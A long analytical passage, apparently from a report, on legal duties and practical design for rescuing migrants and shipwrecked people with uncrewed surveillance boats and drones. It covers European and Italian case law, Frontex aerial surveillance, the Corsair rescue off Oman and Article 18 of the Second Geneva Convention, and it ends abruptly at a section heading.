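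According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Returning migrants to Libya without examining their case* (2012), the judges unanimously found that the passengers were within Italy's jurisdiction because Italian crews had "continuous and exclusive" control over them from boarding until the handover. Italy had argued that the operation was a rescue on the high seas and that it had exercised only minimal control over the passengers. The Court found that Italy knew or should have known how Libya treated migrants, and that it could not rely on its agreements with Libya or on the passengers' failure to ask for asylum. It also found that Italy had expelled them collectively, without looking at anyone's situation, and awarded each applicant €15,000.

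Italian courts have applied similar reasoning to a private master. On 30 July 2018 the *Asso 28*, an Italian towboat, rescued 101 people from a dinghy, including unaccompanied children and pregnant women, and its captain handed them over to a Libyan patrol boat. Italy's highest appeal court upheld the captain's conviction on two counts of abandonment, with a suspended one-year prison sentence. Verfassungsblog's *Refoulement As A Crime* (2024) describes this as the first time a court had held an individual criminally responsible for failing to respect non-refoulement. Italian law has no specific crime of refoulement, so prosecutors relied on ordinary offences. The rescue took place in Libya's search and rescue region, but Libya was still not a lawful destination. According to ANSA's *Handing over migrants to Tripoli is a crime* (2024), the court's reason was that Libya is not a safe port.

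Other Italian rulings protect masters who refuse to involve Libya. In 2024 a court in Crotone annulled the detention of the charity ship *Humanity 1* after a dispute with the Libyan coastguard. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) places the ruling in a line of Italian cases holding that Libya does not qualify as a place of safety. In a case about people held on an Italian coastguard ship for ten days, Italy's highest court added that a safe place must offer more than physical safety, according to a summary by the EU asylum agency (EUAA).

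In all these cases, a ship had taken people aboard or was rescuing them. The survey boat has nobody aboard, and its operator's main decision is whom to tell.

### *S.S. and Others v Italy*

In November 2017, about 150 people were in a dinghy 33 nautical miles north of Tripoli when someone aboard called the Italian rescue centre. The centre asked all nearby ships to help and the Libyan centre to take charge. The charity ship *Sea-Watch 3* offered to coordinate on the scene, but the Libyans chose their own patrol boat, the *Ras Jadir*.

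Survivors said that the patrol boat's approach raised a swell that threw people into the water, and that its crew provided no life jackets and beat people with ropes. A French warship, an Italian navy helicopter and an EU aircraft were also there but did not take part in the rescue. According to *A Sound Legal Argument, but the Wrong Medium* (Biondi, 2025), *Sea-Watch 3* rescued 59 people, 47 were returned to Libya and at least 20 died.

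The European Court of Human Rights rejected the survivors' case as inadmissible in a decision published in June 2025. It held that Italy controlled neither the area nor the people, and that the officers in Rome could not influence the Libyan crew, who had ignored even requests from the Italian helicopter. It also held that starting a rescue did not by itself create jurisdiction. The Court did not say that Italy had acted lawfully. The Court's *Inadmissibility decision concerning Italy* (2025) states that other international law, including the rules on rescue, refugees and State responsibility, still governed the events, but that the Court had no power to enforce it.

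One of the Court's reasons was that States might avoid coordinating rescues if doing so brought everyone in the boat within their jurisdiction. Spijkerboer (2025), in *Disneyland Strasbourg*, replies that Italy has already been avoiding rescues since *Hirsi*, because that judgment attached responsibility to taking people aboard. This is a good reply, but it also supports the Court's concern, since it shows a State changing its behaviour at sea to avoid responsibility under a judgment.

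Biondi thinks the applicants' theory was sound but did not fit the facts of their case. In an earlier incident, on 10 May 2017, *Sea-Watch 3* was first on the scene and better equipped, but the Italian centre allegedly told it to stand by and gave command to the Libyans. If so, Italy chose which ship made the rescue and therefore where the people ended up.

### The Heron study

Frontex watches the sea north of Libya with several planes and a Heron, a large Israeli-built drone based in Malta. In 2022 the research group Border Forensics and Human Rights Watch published a study of what happens after these aircraft find a boat.

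Border Forensics' *Airborne Complicity* explains that there was no public list of the aircraft because private companies own them. The researchers identified them from call signs and transponder codes, then bought their flight tracks for May 2020 to September 2022. A surveillance aircraft usually flies a regular search pattern, so a sudden loop or U-turn suggests that it has found something. The team wrote software to detect these turns. They compared the flights with interception records from Frontex and from classified EU documents, and with data on crossings and deaths.

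They reconstructed the events of 30 July 2021 in detail. At 05:20 universal time the drone left its usual route and looped over one spot, probably because it had found a wooden boat with about 20 men aboard. *Sea-Watch 3* was 30 nautical miles to the south, busy with another rescue. It later came across the Libyan coastguard intercepting the wooden boat inside Malta's search and rescue region, but the *Sea-Watch 3* crew had received no alert from Frontex. Frontex's database recorded five detections that day, and the positions of the five interceptions in the EU documents appear to match at least three of the drone's unusual turns.

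Libyan forces returned 32,400 people in 2021, and the study attributes almost a third of these returns to information from Frontex's aircraft. It also found that hours flown had a moderate to strong correlation with interceptions but none with the death rate. According to Human Rights Watch (2022), Frontex reported 433 detections in the central Mediterranean in 2021, but only 21 Mayday alerts there between January 2020 and April 2022.

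The reconstruction is stronger evidence than the correlation. On a calm day more boats leave Libya, patrols intercept more of them, and Frontex has more reason to fly, so flights and interceptions could rise together even if no alert ever reached Tripoli. The finding about deaths is also weak, because nobody records every sinking and an aircraft might save people without measurably changing the overall death rate. The estimate of almost a third doesn't depend on either correlation, but it doesn't show how many of those people would otherwise have reached Europe and how many would have drowned.

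Frontex is partly responsible for the gaps in the evidence. The researchers filed 30 requests for documents. For the 27 it had processed, Frontex identified thousands of relevant documents and released 86, many of them heavily redacted.

### Frontex's reply and its practice since

Frontex says its surveillance saves lives and that it must alert every responsible coastal authority, including Libya's. It told Human Rights Watch that it sent Mayday alerts only when there was a risk of imminent loss of life. More recently, it has said that passing information only to State rescue centres prevents confusion, duplication and unsafe responses.

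The 2017 deaths lend some support to that last point, because two ships competing for the same dinghy can be dangerous. But the better remedy is to put the most capable ship in charge, which requires the other ships to know about the dinghy. Frontex's duty to tell the responsible centre doesn't prevent it from telling others too. A private message to Tripoli can save people from drowning but still lead to their detention and torture, so the argument that it saves lives answers only part of the criticism.

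Frontex now broadcasts far more often. The recent figures below come from slides Frontex (2026) presented on 18 May to an EU contact group on rescue. They cover aerial surveillance outside its joint operations with member States.

| | Central Mediterranean, 2020–22 | Outside joint operations, 2025 | Outside joint operations, 2026 to May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats sighted | 433 (2021 only) | 782 | 169 |
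| Mayday relays | 21 (28 months) | 216 | 55 |
| Relays per 100 sightings | About 2 | 28 | 33 |

The first column covers a smaller area and mixes two periods, so the comparison is rough, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a rise this large. Frontex aircraft also dropped life rafts in three rescues in 2025 and 2026. Charities told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that they increasingly receive Frontex's alerts, a change Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer had proposed in 2023.

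Information has continued to flow to Libya. In the annual report for 2025, which Frontex (2026) published in July, the Officer writes that sharing sightings with countries accused of serious abuses remains "an issue of serious concern". The Officer also reports gunfire at migrant boats and charity vessels during Libyan operations, yet calls the aircraft critically important for saving lives. The fleet is still growing, and a second Heron now patrols the sea between Libya and Crete.

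More broadcasts make it more likely that a ship other than a Libyan patrol will receive the alert. The broadcast also has to include enough information for that ship to find the migrant boat, as the case of the two boats in July 2025 showed.

### Seeing without touching

A government lawyer defending a drone flight could argue that human rights duties depend on jurisdiction, and that jurisdiction depends on control. On this argument, a pilot who watches a boat from hundreds of kilometres away has no control over the people aboard and so owes them nothing under human rights law.

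For now, this argument would probably succeed before the European Court of Human Rights. In *S.S.*, the court found that Italy did not have control, even though an Italian helicopter was overhead and its crew spoke to the Libyans.

The argument relies on too narrow an idea of control. The pilot can't touch the people in the boat, but whoever sends the coordinates may decide which ship reaches them. Lawyers call this "contactless control". *The Architecture of Functional Jurisdiction* (2020), which examined *S.S.* while it was pending, bases jurisdiction on the exercise of "public powers", inside or outside a State's territory. A State that patrols an area, identifies a boat and selects its rescuer is using such powers. The UN Human Rights Committee reached a similar result in *A.S. and others v Italy*, relying on the victims' dependence on the Italian authorities.

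Functional jurisdiction suits surveillance better than a test based on physical custody, but it needs a limit. Almost any government decision affects someone abroad, and the European Court has refused to let effects alone create jurisdiction. It could workably be limited to cases where the State selected the rescuer when it knew of a safer one. A State would then not become liable merely by taking a distress call, which addresses the Court's worry about discouraging rescue.

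Responsibility for aid or assistance does not depend on jurisdiction over the victims. Under Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on State responsibility, a State is responsible if it knowingly helps another State commit an act that would be wrongful for both of them. Knowledge would be easy to prove, given the published evidence about Libya. Intention would be harder to prove, because the Commission's commentary requires that the State helped with a view to facilitating the wrong, and a State would answer that it wanted to prevent drownings.

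Finding a court that can apply the rule is also hard. Fabian Endemann, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Judging a Ghost* (2025), explains that an international court normally cannot decide a case if it must first rule on the conduct of a State that has not accepted its authority. To hold Italy responsible for assisting Libya, the European Court would first have to find that Libya acted wrongfully, and Libya is not a party to the Convention. The Court has avoided this problem before by judging only the European State's own act, such as extraditing someone to a country where they risk torture. For a drone, the equivalent act would be sending the coordinates. Endemann argues that the Court could have taken a similar approach in *S.S.* but chose not to.

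The table gives a rough assessment of how a State's drone operation would fare under each theory if the people ended up in Libya.

| What the State does | Control, as in *S.S.* | Functional jurisdiction | Aid or assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts every centre and all ships | Very unlikely | Weak case | Weak case |
| Alerts only Tripoli, though a charity ship is nearer | Unlikely | Strong case | Strong case, if it knew of the ship and the risk |
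| Guides the patrol in and tells the charity ship to stand by | Arguable | Very strong case | Very strong case |

Frontex is in a different position from a State, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU agencies and has no clause limiting it to people within a jurisdiction. In 2025 Biondi suggested that a pending case in the EU courts, *Sea-Watch v Frontex*, might offer a stronger legal route, and thought the case most likely concerned the interception of 30 July 2021.

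Human rights treaties do not directly bind a private survey company, and the *Asso 28* ruling concerned people the captain had already taken aboard. An operator who sends an honest alert to every centre and ship therefore faces little legal risk from these cases, even if a Libyan patrol arrives first.

### Choices for the designer

Someone has to decide in advance whether software or a person selects the recipients. With a fixed list, the message goes out quickly at three in the morning, and a tired or frightened watchkeeper cannot leave out a centre whose involvement would be inconvenient. But lists go out of date, and a list containing only the responsible centre would build the worst outcome into every voyage. A person can notice that a charity ship is 10 nautical miles away or that a centre's telephone is dead. A sensible compromise is for the software to send to a fixed minimum list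 as soon as a watchkeeper confirms the boat, and for the watchkeeper to add recipients but not remove any. (How to stop anyone from silently suppressing the alert altogether is a matter for the rescue rule.)

The minimum list should include the responsible centre, even if it is Libya's, because a Libyan patrol may be the only vessel that can arrive before a boat sinks. It should also include the nearest European centres and an open broadcast, because no other ship can offer an alternative if the operator sends only a private message to Tripoli.

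Broadcasting also has risks. Armed patrols hear the same message as the charity ships, and nobody can recall it. Frontex fairly warns that misused or repeated Mayday calls can divert ships from real emergencies. Operators can reduce this problem by numbering each case, marking updates as updates and announcing when the rescue is over. SOS MEDITERRANEE reports that Mayday relays from its civilian aircraft have led to rescues, which is some evidence that broadcasting works. Operators should send pictures to the centres privately, because showing passengers' faces could expose them or their families to reprisals.

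The last choice is what records to keep. When journalists asked about the July 2025 broadcasts, Frontex could not check what its crews had said, because it neither records its radio traffic nor keeps transcripts. An uncrewed vessel already sends its voice and video over a data link, so storing them costs little. The record should include the original video, the radio audio, each message and its recipients, each reply, and the vessel's own track.

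The operator also has to keep the record for years. The European Court published its decision in *S.S.* more than seven and a half years after the deaths, so an operator who deletes video after 90 days would have none to give a court in a similar case. Ten years would be a safer period for any encounter with people in possible distress, while footage of empty sea can be deleted within weeks.

Investigators, courts and lawyers for survivors should be able to get the record even if the operator does not cooperate. Depositing a sealed copy with the flag State would help with a commercial vessel, but much less with a government drone, because the government would be holding any evidence against itself. An independent body, such as an ombudsman or a court registry, would be better. Whoever holds the record should not give the passengers' images to the authorities of a country they fled, and should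 keep a log of who has viewed it.

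## Giving help without a crew

After the operator raises the alarm, the survey boat may be the only vessel near the people in distress for an hour or more. Reporting them does not end the duty to help. The help the boat can give in that hour depends largely on the equipment its owner fitted before it left port.

### Chapter 21 of the MASS Code

Chapter 21 of the MASS Code, which is still voluntary, covers search and rescue. It restates the master's duty under SOLAS, and IMO adds four provisions for ships that may have no crew:

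- The ship and its remote operations centre should have a plan, specific to that ship, that enables the master to help people in distress.
- Any rescue equipment on board should be safe to use without a crew.
- The ship should be able to accommodate survivors safely until they reach a place of safety.
- Survivors should have instructions, a way to talk to the remote operations centre, and access to whatever the ship carries for their safety.

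The provisions on equipment and accommodation became stronger during drafting. In the Code, goals state the aim, functional requirements set the criteria for meeting it, and expected performances give the detail. In the draft that Halog describes, equipment and accommodation were only expected performances under the requirement for a plan, so a shipbuilder could have argued that a plan to call other ships was enough. In the adopted Code they are functional requirements, which makes that argument harder. Communication with survivors is still an expected performance.

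The wording leaves gaps. The equipment provision applies to equipment "provided on board" and does not expressly require any. The accommodation provision applies to "persons retrieved on board", so an owner could argue that a ship with no means of retrieving people does not need space for them. A footnote weakens this argument by citing SOLAS regulation III/17-1, which requires ships to have plans for recovering people from the water. Halog points out that, under IMO's guidelines on these plans, each ship should carry recovery equipment. But chapter III of SOLAS, unlike chapter V, generally does not apply to cargo ships as small as the survey boat. A flag State may also leave chapter 21 off a ship's certificate if it considers the existing rules sufficient.

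Survivors on a large crewless ship would also face hazards that a crew would normally keep them away from. Some ships put out engine-room fires by flooding the space with carbon dioxide, which would kill anyone sheltering there. The Code's fire chapter therefore provides for warnings on board before and during a discharge. Its machinery chapter guards against remote starts while "authorized persons" are working on the equipment, but that protection does not cover survivors who enter by mistake. A designer should give survivors a separate shelter and lock the machinery spaces.

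### Whether a crewless ship owes less

How much we can reasonably expect of a crewless ship depends partly on what counts as a rescue. Halog reads the duty to "render assistance" to people a ship finds as a duty to contribute to their rescue in a general way. Going "to the rescue" of people the master has heard about means more: getting them aboard, giving them food, water and medical treatment, and taking them ashore. Writers who favour a lower standard for crewless ships rely on the excuse for not going to the rescue, so even if they are right, the survey boat still has to assist people it finds.

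Halog replies that shipbuilders could fit devices to help people climb aboard and an emergency space with food, water and basic medical supplies, though nobody would be there to treat the injured. Halog also quotes Mandrioli, whose thesis covers autonomous ships in the law of the sea. Mandrioli rejects purely economic reasons for reducing the help that ships give, and argues that a technology that "maximizes profits minimizing human lives' protection" would be hard to accept ethically or legally.

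Neither position works well for a 7-metre boat with no cabin. Such a boat might carry 450 kg, or about five adults in wet clothes. The forty people in the dinghy weigh about 3 tonnes. If every ship had to be able to take aboard everyone it met, nobody could operate a small boat, crewed or uncrewed. Article 98 does not ban small crewed boats, and no sensible court would punish someone alone in a 7-metre fishing boat for failing to take forty people aboard.

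The lower standard requires too little. The person in the fishing boat would probably have a rope, a ladder, a few life jackets and a torch, and could talk to the people in distress. An owner can fit a substitute for each of these on a boat without a crew. An owner who chooses not to makes the boat less able to help, and should not be able to use that as an excuse.

A fairer standard is to require an autonomous vessel to give the help that a crewed boat of the same size could give, except for anything that needs a person on board. The survey boat would then need a loudspeaker and microphone, a searchlight, floats that the operator can release, a grab line around the hull, and steps that reach below the waterline, but not a cabin. A 100-metre cargo ship would need much more, because a crewed ship of that size has shelter, drinking water and a rescue boat. The owner could consider cost when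 choosing a ladder, but would still have to fit one.

### Standing by

The operator's first task is to divert the boat and tell the rescue coordination centre when it will arrive. The boat can travel at full speed most of the way but should slow down well before it gets there, because its wash could swamp the dinghy.

If another vessel is coming and the dinghy is stable, the survey boat should usually stand by and keep the dinghy in sight. About 150 metres downwind is a good place to wait. If the engine fails there, the boat will probably drift away from anyone in the water, since its hull catches more wind than a swimmer's head. If the engine failed upwind, the boat could drift into them.

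At night, a searchlight shows people in the dinghy that someone has found them and helps the next ship find them. The operator should point it at the water beside the dinghy, to avoid dazzling anyone, and switch it off if a helicopter crew asks. People may try to swim towards the light, so the operator should speak to them before switching it on.

The first announcement should be that nobody is aboard the autonomous vessel, because people who expect a crew to pull them in may jump. The second should be to stay seated and spread out. The owner can record both in the languages common on the route, but the operator also needs a live microphone to ask how many people are below deck, whether anyone is ill and how much drinking water is left. The operator should not promise a destination, because someone else usually chooses it.

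### Getting floats to people

Life jackets and floats should reach the people before the boat does, in case its approach causes a capsize. The operator should release them upwind. In a wind of 10 m/s, a swimmer drifts at about 0.19 m/s, according to the figures Angelis and Boukas used. If a light float drifts at 4% of the wind speed, or 0.4 m/s, it gains on the swimmer at 0.21 m/s and closes a 60-metre gap in nearly five minutes. A float released downwind would drift out of reach.

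*Design and Control of the "QuadBoat"* (Zhang, Huang and Qian, 2026) lists several small rescue boats that do little more than this. EMILY, a remotely controlled boat for reaching drowning people, dates from 2010. SWIFT is a cheap craft that carries flotation through surf at up to 12 knots. ROAZ, a catamaran, uses infrared and colour cameras to find people and can release survival capsules. All three suit a swimmer who is awake and can hold on.

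An aerial drone can arrive sooner and does not make waves. In January 2018, lifeguards at Lennox Head in Australia used a drone to drop an inflatable float to two teenagers in heavy surf, who used it to get back to the beach. Accuracy depends on height and speed, because a falling float keeps the drone's forward motion. If the drone is flying at 5 m/s, a float dropped from 10 metres lands about 7 metres ahead of the release point, and one dropped from 60 metres lands about 17 metres ahead, before allowing for wind. A pilot should therefore hover low and slightly upwind.

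A small drone can carry only one or two floats, which is enough for two people, but a group of forty could fight over them. To help people in a full dinghy, an aircraft needs to drop life rafts, as Frontex's planes have done.

### Coming alongside

Because a close approach is dangerous, the survey boat should attempt one only if people are in the water or the dinghy is sinking. People in an overloaded boat are most likely to rush to one side, which can capsize it, when rescue is a few metres away. Approaching the bow or stern at walking pace gives them less reason to crowd along one side. If they stand up, the operator should back the survey boat away, repeat the instructions and wait.

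Swimmers need a different approach because the propeller could injure them. The operator can stop about 20 metres upwind, turn off the motor and let the boat drift down to them, trailing a floating line. If the boat drifts at the same rate as the float, this takes about a minute and a half. If the boat misses them, the operator has to wait until everyone is clear before restarting the motor. Checking this requires a camera that shows the water around the stern, where someone may be holding on.

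The software must not restart the motor by itself during a rescue. An automatic return to a preset point, like the one on the craft in the Lake Erie collision, is useful for collecting water samples, but it could start a propeller near people in the water. One switch at the remote operations centre should disable this function and every other automatic movement.

The boat also needs a limit on how many people climb aboard, but the operator cannot physically enforce it. A grab line lets the boat support more people than it can carry on deck, because someone floating in a life jacket and holding the line adds very little weight. The operator can ask for children and the weakest swimmers to board first, but the strongest may board before them.

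Taking people aboard also changes the operator's legal position. The captain of the *Asso 28* was convicted for handing over people already aboard his ship. An operator with five survivors on deck faces the same decision about whether to hand them over if a Libyan patrol arrives, and should ask the coordination centre for a different vessel.

At the handover, the operator should stop the motor again and let the other ship's crew come to the survivors. The operator should count people before and after the transfer, because if the numbers differ, somebody may still be in the sea. The operator should also tell the crew about injuries and how long each person was in the water.

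### What fails without a crew

Every method so far requires survivors to listen, hold on or climb. An unconscious person can do none of these. A crew member can reach over the side, turn the person's face out of the water, put a strap under their arms and begin resuscitation. Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, likewise expects robots to have limited value for severely injured people unless medics are there too.

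People who are awake may also be too weak to help themselves. Dockwalk describes how the crew of the superyacht *Plvs Vltra* went to a sunken cargo ship 50 nautical miles off Oman and found ten sailors in the water, exhausted and soaked in diesel. The waves were 3 to 4 metres high, and the fumes were weakening the men further. The captain decided to take the yacht itself to them. An uncrewed boat could have made the same approach, but the men would have had to climb its wet, rolling hull with fuel on their hands.

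Crews also change plans when they see that one will not work. HM Coastguard recounts a helicopter rescue in which Abi, a winch paramedic, intended to lift two exhausted sailors from a yacht one at a time. It took her several attempts to reach them, and by then the yacht was breaking up, so she decided to take both at once. A remote operator can change a plan too, but is limited to the equipment aboard and what the cameras show.

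The QuadBoat is an attempt to build a robot that can lift people out of the water. Zhang and colleagues modelled it on fisher spiders. It has four jointed legs, each ending in a float and thruster, and can raise its body, move over a floating object and pick it up. They tested its control in a pool 6 metres square, where it followed circles and figures of eight with an average error of less than 2 cm. To test whether it could follow a target by camera, they used a printed marker on a pole.

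Owners can't yet rely on a machine like the prototype. It weighs 25 kg and can carry 20 kg, so it could not lift an adult. Making it about 1.6 times as large in every direction would multiply its buoyancy by four, enough for a person of 80 kg. The legs would then carry four times the load on longer levers, so their motors would need more than six times the torque. The prototype moved at about 0.06 m/s in the tests, for accuracy. Even at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, it would take 21 minutes to travel a kilometre. A larger boat would have to carry the machine to the scene, where the machine would still have to lift a limp person safely in waves.

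### The Corsair rescue off Oman

At 03:33 local time on 9 June 2026, a US Army Apache helicopter with two aviators aboard went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said that Iran had shot it down. An official quoted in ABC News' *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026) said that a US Navy drone boat located the men, who were able to board it, and took them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reported both to be in a stable condition. (The Maritime Executive's *USV Rescues Two U.S. Army Helicopter Pilots* puts the crash at about 01:30.)

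The boat was a Corsair, built by the Texas company Saronic. It is 7.3 metres long, about the size of the survey boat, has a top speed of 35 knots and can carry up to 454 kg. Task Force 59, the Navy's unit for uncrewed systems in the Middle East, had begun using Corsairs there in late March. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) reports that, according to Captain Tim Hawkins of Central Command, the boat was chosen for its proximity and capability. It was part of a much larger effort. According to Forces News' *How a US Navy sea drone unit rescued Apache crew*, the Army's 82nd Airborne Division and the Navy's command for the region led the rescue together, and the Air Force and other Navy units helped.

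Central Command gave the time to rescue as about two hours, but news reports differ on what that covers. According to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026), the boat arrived roughly two hours after the crash. AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* describes a two-hour operation that ended with the helicopter lift. Nextgov's version matters for planning because it would mean the men were in the water for about two hours.

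People did much of the work in this rescue, though headlines gave the drone most of the credit. Commanders chose the boat and sent it. Military officials told US media that an operator piloted it remotely, according to AFP. The aviators got themselves aboard, and a helicopter crew took them off. How much of the steering the operator left to software is not public.

It is also unclear who or what found the men. ABC News' source credits the boat, but Swanson writes in *Unmanned Ship to the Rescue* that it went to the survivors' known location. Both could be true if the Navy had a rough position and the boat's cameras then located the men. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* says the Corsair's automatic detection would have helped, and DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* says its sensors probably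 did help. These are inferences from the boat's specifications. Saronic confirmed to DefenseScoop only that the military had acknowledged using a Corsair.

The rescue is therefore evidence about remote control, not about whether software can recognise distress or decide to help. It also did not test a conflict between the boat's owner and the people in the water, because the armed forces that owned the boat wanted to recover their own aviators.

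The rescue is still good evidence against the claim that nobody can reasonably expect a boat without a crew to rescue them. A 7-metre boat with no cabin took two people out of the sea and carried them to a helicopter. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, told AFP the drone's part in the rescue was a "surprise", because such boats do surveillance and aren't necessarily equipped for search and rescue. Saronic lists search and rescue among the Corsair's uses, but Swanson found no obvious steps or handholds in the company's publicity photographs. Saronic did not answer when Swanson asked how the men were supposed to board.

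Boarding would have been the hardest part for most people. Swanson notes that an inflated life jacket makes it nearly impossible to climb a steep hull. Mario Vittone, a retired Coast Guard rescue swimmer, told Swanson that the aviators had undoubtedly learned how the Corsair works and how to board one. The task force's former commander, Michael Brasseur, said that it had also practised such rescues "in benign situations".

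A crowded dinghy differs from this rescue in nearly every respect:

| | The two aviators | Forty people in a dinghy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Perhaps 200 kg with their kit, less than half the boat's limit | About 3 tonnes, nearly seven times the limit |
| Training | Survival training, and probably practice with this type of boat | Usually none, and some may be unable to swim |
| Condition | Reportedly uninjured | May include children and people who are ill or exhausted |
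| Behaviour | Waiting for a boat from their own forces | May fear the boat, rush to one side or jump |
| Water | Warm, in the Gulf of Oman in June | Depends on the place and season |
| Next step | A military helicopter for two people | A ship with room for forty, and a port that will accept them |

Vittone expects cruise and commercial ships to carry boats like the Corsair, and thinks autonomous aerial drones will do all offshore searching within a decade. Swanson expects builders to add steps, handholds and robotic lifts. Steps and handholds need no new technology, so an owner could fit them now.

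### Whether to divert

Whether a boat can help often depends on its distance from the people in distress. Suppose the rescue coordination centre tells the survey boat's operator about people in the water 12 nautical miles (22 km) away. The boat would take 90 minutes to get there at 8 knots, while a helicopter could arrive in 40. The operator has to decide whether to send the boat.

The people will not stay in one place. If *D* is the distance, *v* is the boat's speed and *u* is the speed at which the uncertainty about their position grows, the area where they could be on arrival is:

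area = π × (*uD* / *v*)²

If uncertainty about where the people are grows at 1 knot, after 90 minutes they could be up to 1.5 nautical miles from the expected position, which gives a search area of about 7 square nautical miles (24 km²).

| Rescuer | Time to arrive | Area to search on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Boat at 35 knots, the Corsair's top speed | 21 minutes | 0.4 square nautical miles |
| Helicopter | 40 minutes | 1.4 square nautical miles |
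| Survey boat, leaving immediately | 90 minutes | 7.1 square nautical miles |
| Survey boat, leaving after 40 minutes | 130 minutes | 14.7 square nautical miles |

If the boat's camera can pick out a swimmer's head only within 100 metres on either side, searching 7 square nautical miles at 8 knots takes about eight hours, and the search area keeps growing during that time. Searching the same area for a dinghy visible from half a nautical mile takes less than an hour. The survey boat is therefore much more useful for people still in a dinghy than for lone swimmers.

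Better information about drift can help more than a faster engine. If a good measurement of the current slows the growth in position uncertainty from 1 knot to a quarter of a knot, the search area shrinks by a factor of sixteen, to less than half a square nautical mile. A drifting buoy or an aerial drone that reaches the scene first could provide that measurement, and the helicopter can pass on an updated position even if it has to leave.

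A person in cold water may not survive long enough for any search. The table below compares the two arrival times with rough survival times from a widely copied table published by the United States Search and Rescue Task Force.

| Water temperature | Exhaustion or unconsciousness | Expected survival | When the helicopter arrives, at 40 minutes | When the survey boat arrives, at 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
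| 0–4°C | 15–30 minutes | 30–90 minutes | Perhaps alive, but unlikely to be able to help themselves | Probably dead |
| 4–10°C | 30–60 minutes | 1–3 hours | Alive, perhaps unconscious | Perhaps alive, but unlikely to be able to climb |
| 10–16°C | 1–2 hours | 1–6 hours | Probably conscious | Perhaps able to hold a float |
| 16–21°C | 2–7 hours | 2–40 hours | Conscious | Probably conscious |

The ranges are wide because clothing, body fat, waves and life jackets all matter, and the shock of cold water can kill some people within minutes. A helicopter with a winch operator can save an unconscious person, but an uncrewed boat has to arrive while people can still hold on or climb, and cold hands stop working before the person loses consciousness. In water at 8°C, the survey boat would probably arrive too late to recover anyone from the sea, though it could still help people who had stayed dry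 in a dinghy.

The boat may still be needed even though these figures favour the helicopter, which may turn back with a fault, fail to find the people or have room for only some of them. If the operator waits 40 minutes to find out, the boat arrives 40 minutes later and has to search twice the area. If the boat leaves immediately and the helicopter has everyone aboard after 45 minutes, the boat has travelled 6 nautical miles and needs another 45 minutes to return, so it loses an hour and a half in total.

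If the helicopter failed in one case in ten, the boat would make nine such trips, losing 13.5 hours of surveying, for each one on which its early start mattered. A real chance of saving someone easily justifies that loss. If the water is near freezing and nobody is in a dinghy or raft, the chance may be so small that the operator can reasonably ask the centre whether to continue.

The operator should not make that decision alone. A helicopter on its way does not by itself release a master under V/33, because the rule on requisition refers to other ships. The survey boat should therefore keep going until the centre or the people in distress confirm that its help is no longer needed.

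## Rescue by uncrewed naval craft in war

The US Navy was rescuing its own people when the Corsair picked up two American aviators off Oman. The law of war requires a navy to make a similar effort for enemy sailors whose ship it has just sunk. Uncrewed craft make this harder, because the only vessel near the survivors may be the one that attacked them, and it may have no means of helping.

### Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention

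The Second Geneva Convention protects wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of armed forces at sea. Its *Article 18* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 1949) requires the parties to a conflict, after each engagement, to take "all possible measures" without delay to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. They must also protect these people from ill-treatment, ensure that they receive adequate care, and search for the dead.

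Article 18 goes further than the peacetime duty in requiring a search, but it applies only after an engagement, while an army on land must search "at all times". According to Opinio Juris' *Cyber Operations and GCII Article 18's "End of Engagements" Clause* (2017), the commentary defines an engagement as a battle between armed forces and includes attacks from the air or from land that cause casualties at sea. A pilot who sinks a warship by drone from a base ashore has therefore taken part in one. The end of an engagement is harder to identify. In *The Sea is Still Cruel*, a Royal Navy lawyer's view of the commentary, Barker (2017) points out that a crew may not know their ship is under attack.

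Button (2026) explains in *Search and Rescue and the Law of Armed Conflict at Sea* that between enemies, the Convention takes priority over the rescue treaties, but the peacetime duty to assist still applies between a country at war and neutral countries. An officer commanding a navy drone boat must therefore still help a neutral fishing crew in trouble.

### Who counts as shipwrecked

The ICRC's *Shipwrecked* defines the shipwrecked as people, military or civilian, who are in peril at sea or in other waters because of a misfortune affecting them or their craft, and who refrain from any act of hostility. They don't have to signal surrender or be in the water, so a sailor on a raft or a burning hull can qualify.

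The Convention was written for armed forces. Additional Protocol I of 1977 extends its protection to all shipwrecked civilians, but the United States and Iran, among others, have not joined it. The Fourth Geneva Convention separately requires parties to assist shipwrecked civilians as far as military considerations allow.

### What "possible" means

The duty is one of conduct, so a navy must try with due diligence but does not have to succeed. *The updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* (Demeyere, Henckaerts and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the duty falls on the party to the conflict as a whole. Each part of it, from a ship's captain to a headquarters, must judge in good faith what it can do.

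A ship that fires from far away may be unable to collect anyone. It must still consider other measures, such as giving the position of the sinking, as precisely as it can, to its own authorities, enemy and neutral vessels, and humanitarian organisations. Demeyere and colleagues add that satellites and aerial drones can help to count and locate survivors from a distance. A navy with better cameras can therefore be expected to do more. Under Article 21, a party "may" appeal to neutral ships for help, but if it cannot carry out the rescue itself, Article 18 may require it to make that appeal.

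Governments and the ICRC disagree about how much risk a rescuer must accept. The first two columns below follow Barker's comparison, and the third applies each standard to an uncrewed boat.

| Source | What limits the duty | Effect on an uncrewed boat |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary, 2017 | "Major risk" to personnel | Danger to the boat alone is no excuse |
| UK manual | The party's own security | Unclear, since losing one boat may not affect it |
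| US Commander's Handbook | The security of US forces in one passage, "military interests" in another | "Military interests" could excuse almost any boat with another task |
| US Law of War Manual | Undue risk to lives, or added risk to the vessel from threats | Danger to the boat alone may be an excuse |

The ICRC's standard fits the purpose of Article 18 best because it weighs lives against other lives. But naval officers follow their own country's manual, so the same model of drone boat might have to help under one flag and be free to leave under another. This matters to commanders because, according to the commentary, wilfully leaving shipwrecked people without assistance may amount to wilful killing, one of the most serious violations of the Convention.

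### The argument of *Naval robots and rescue*

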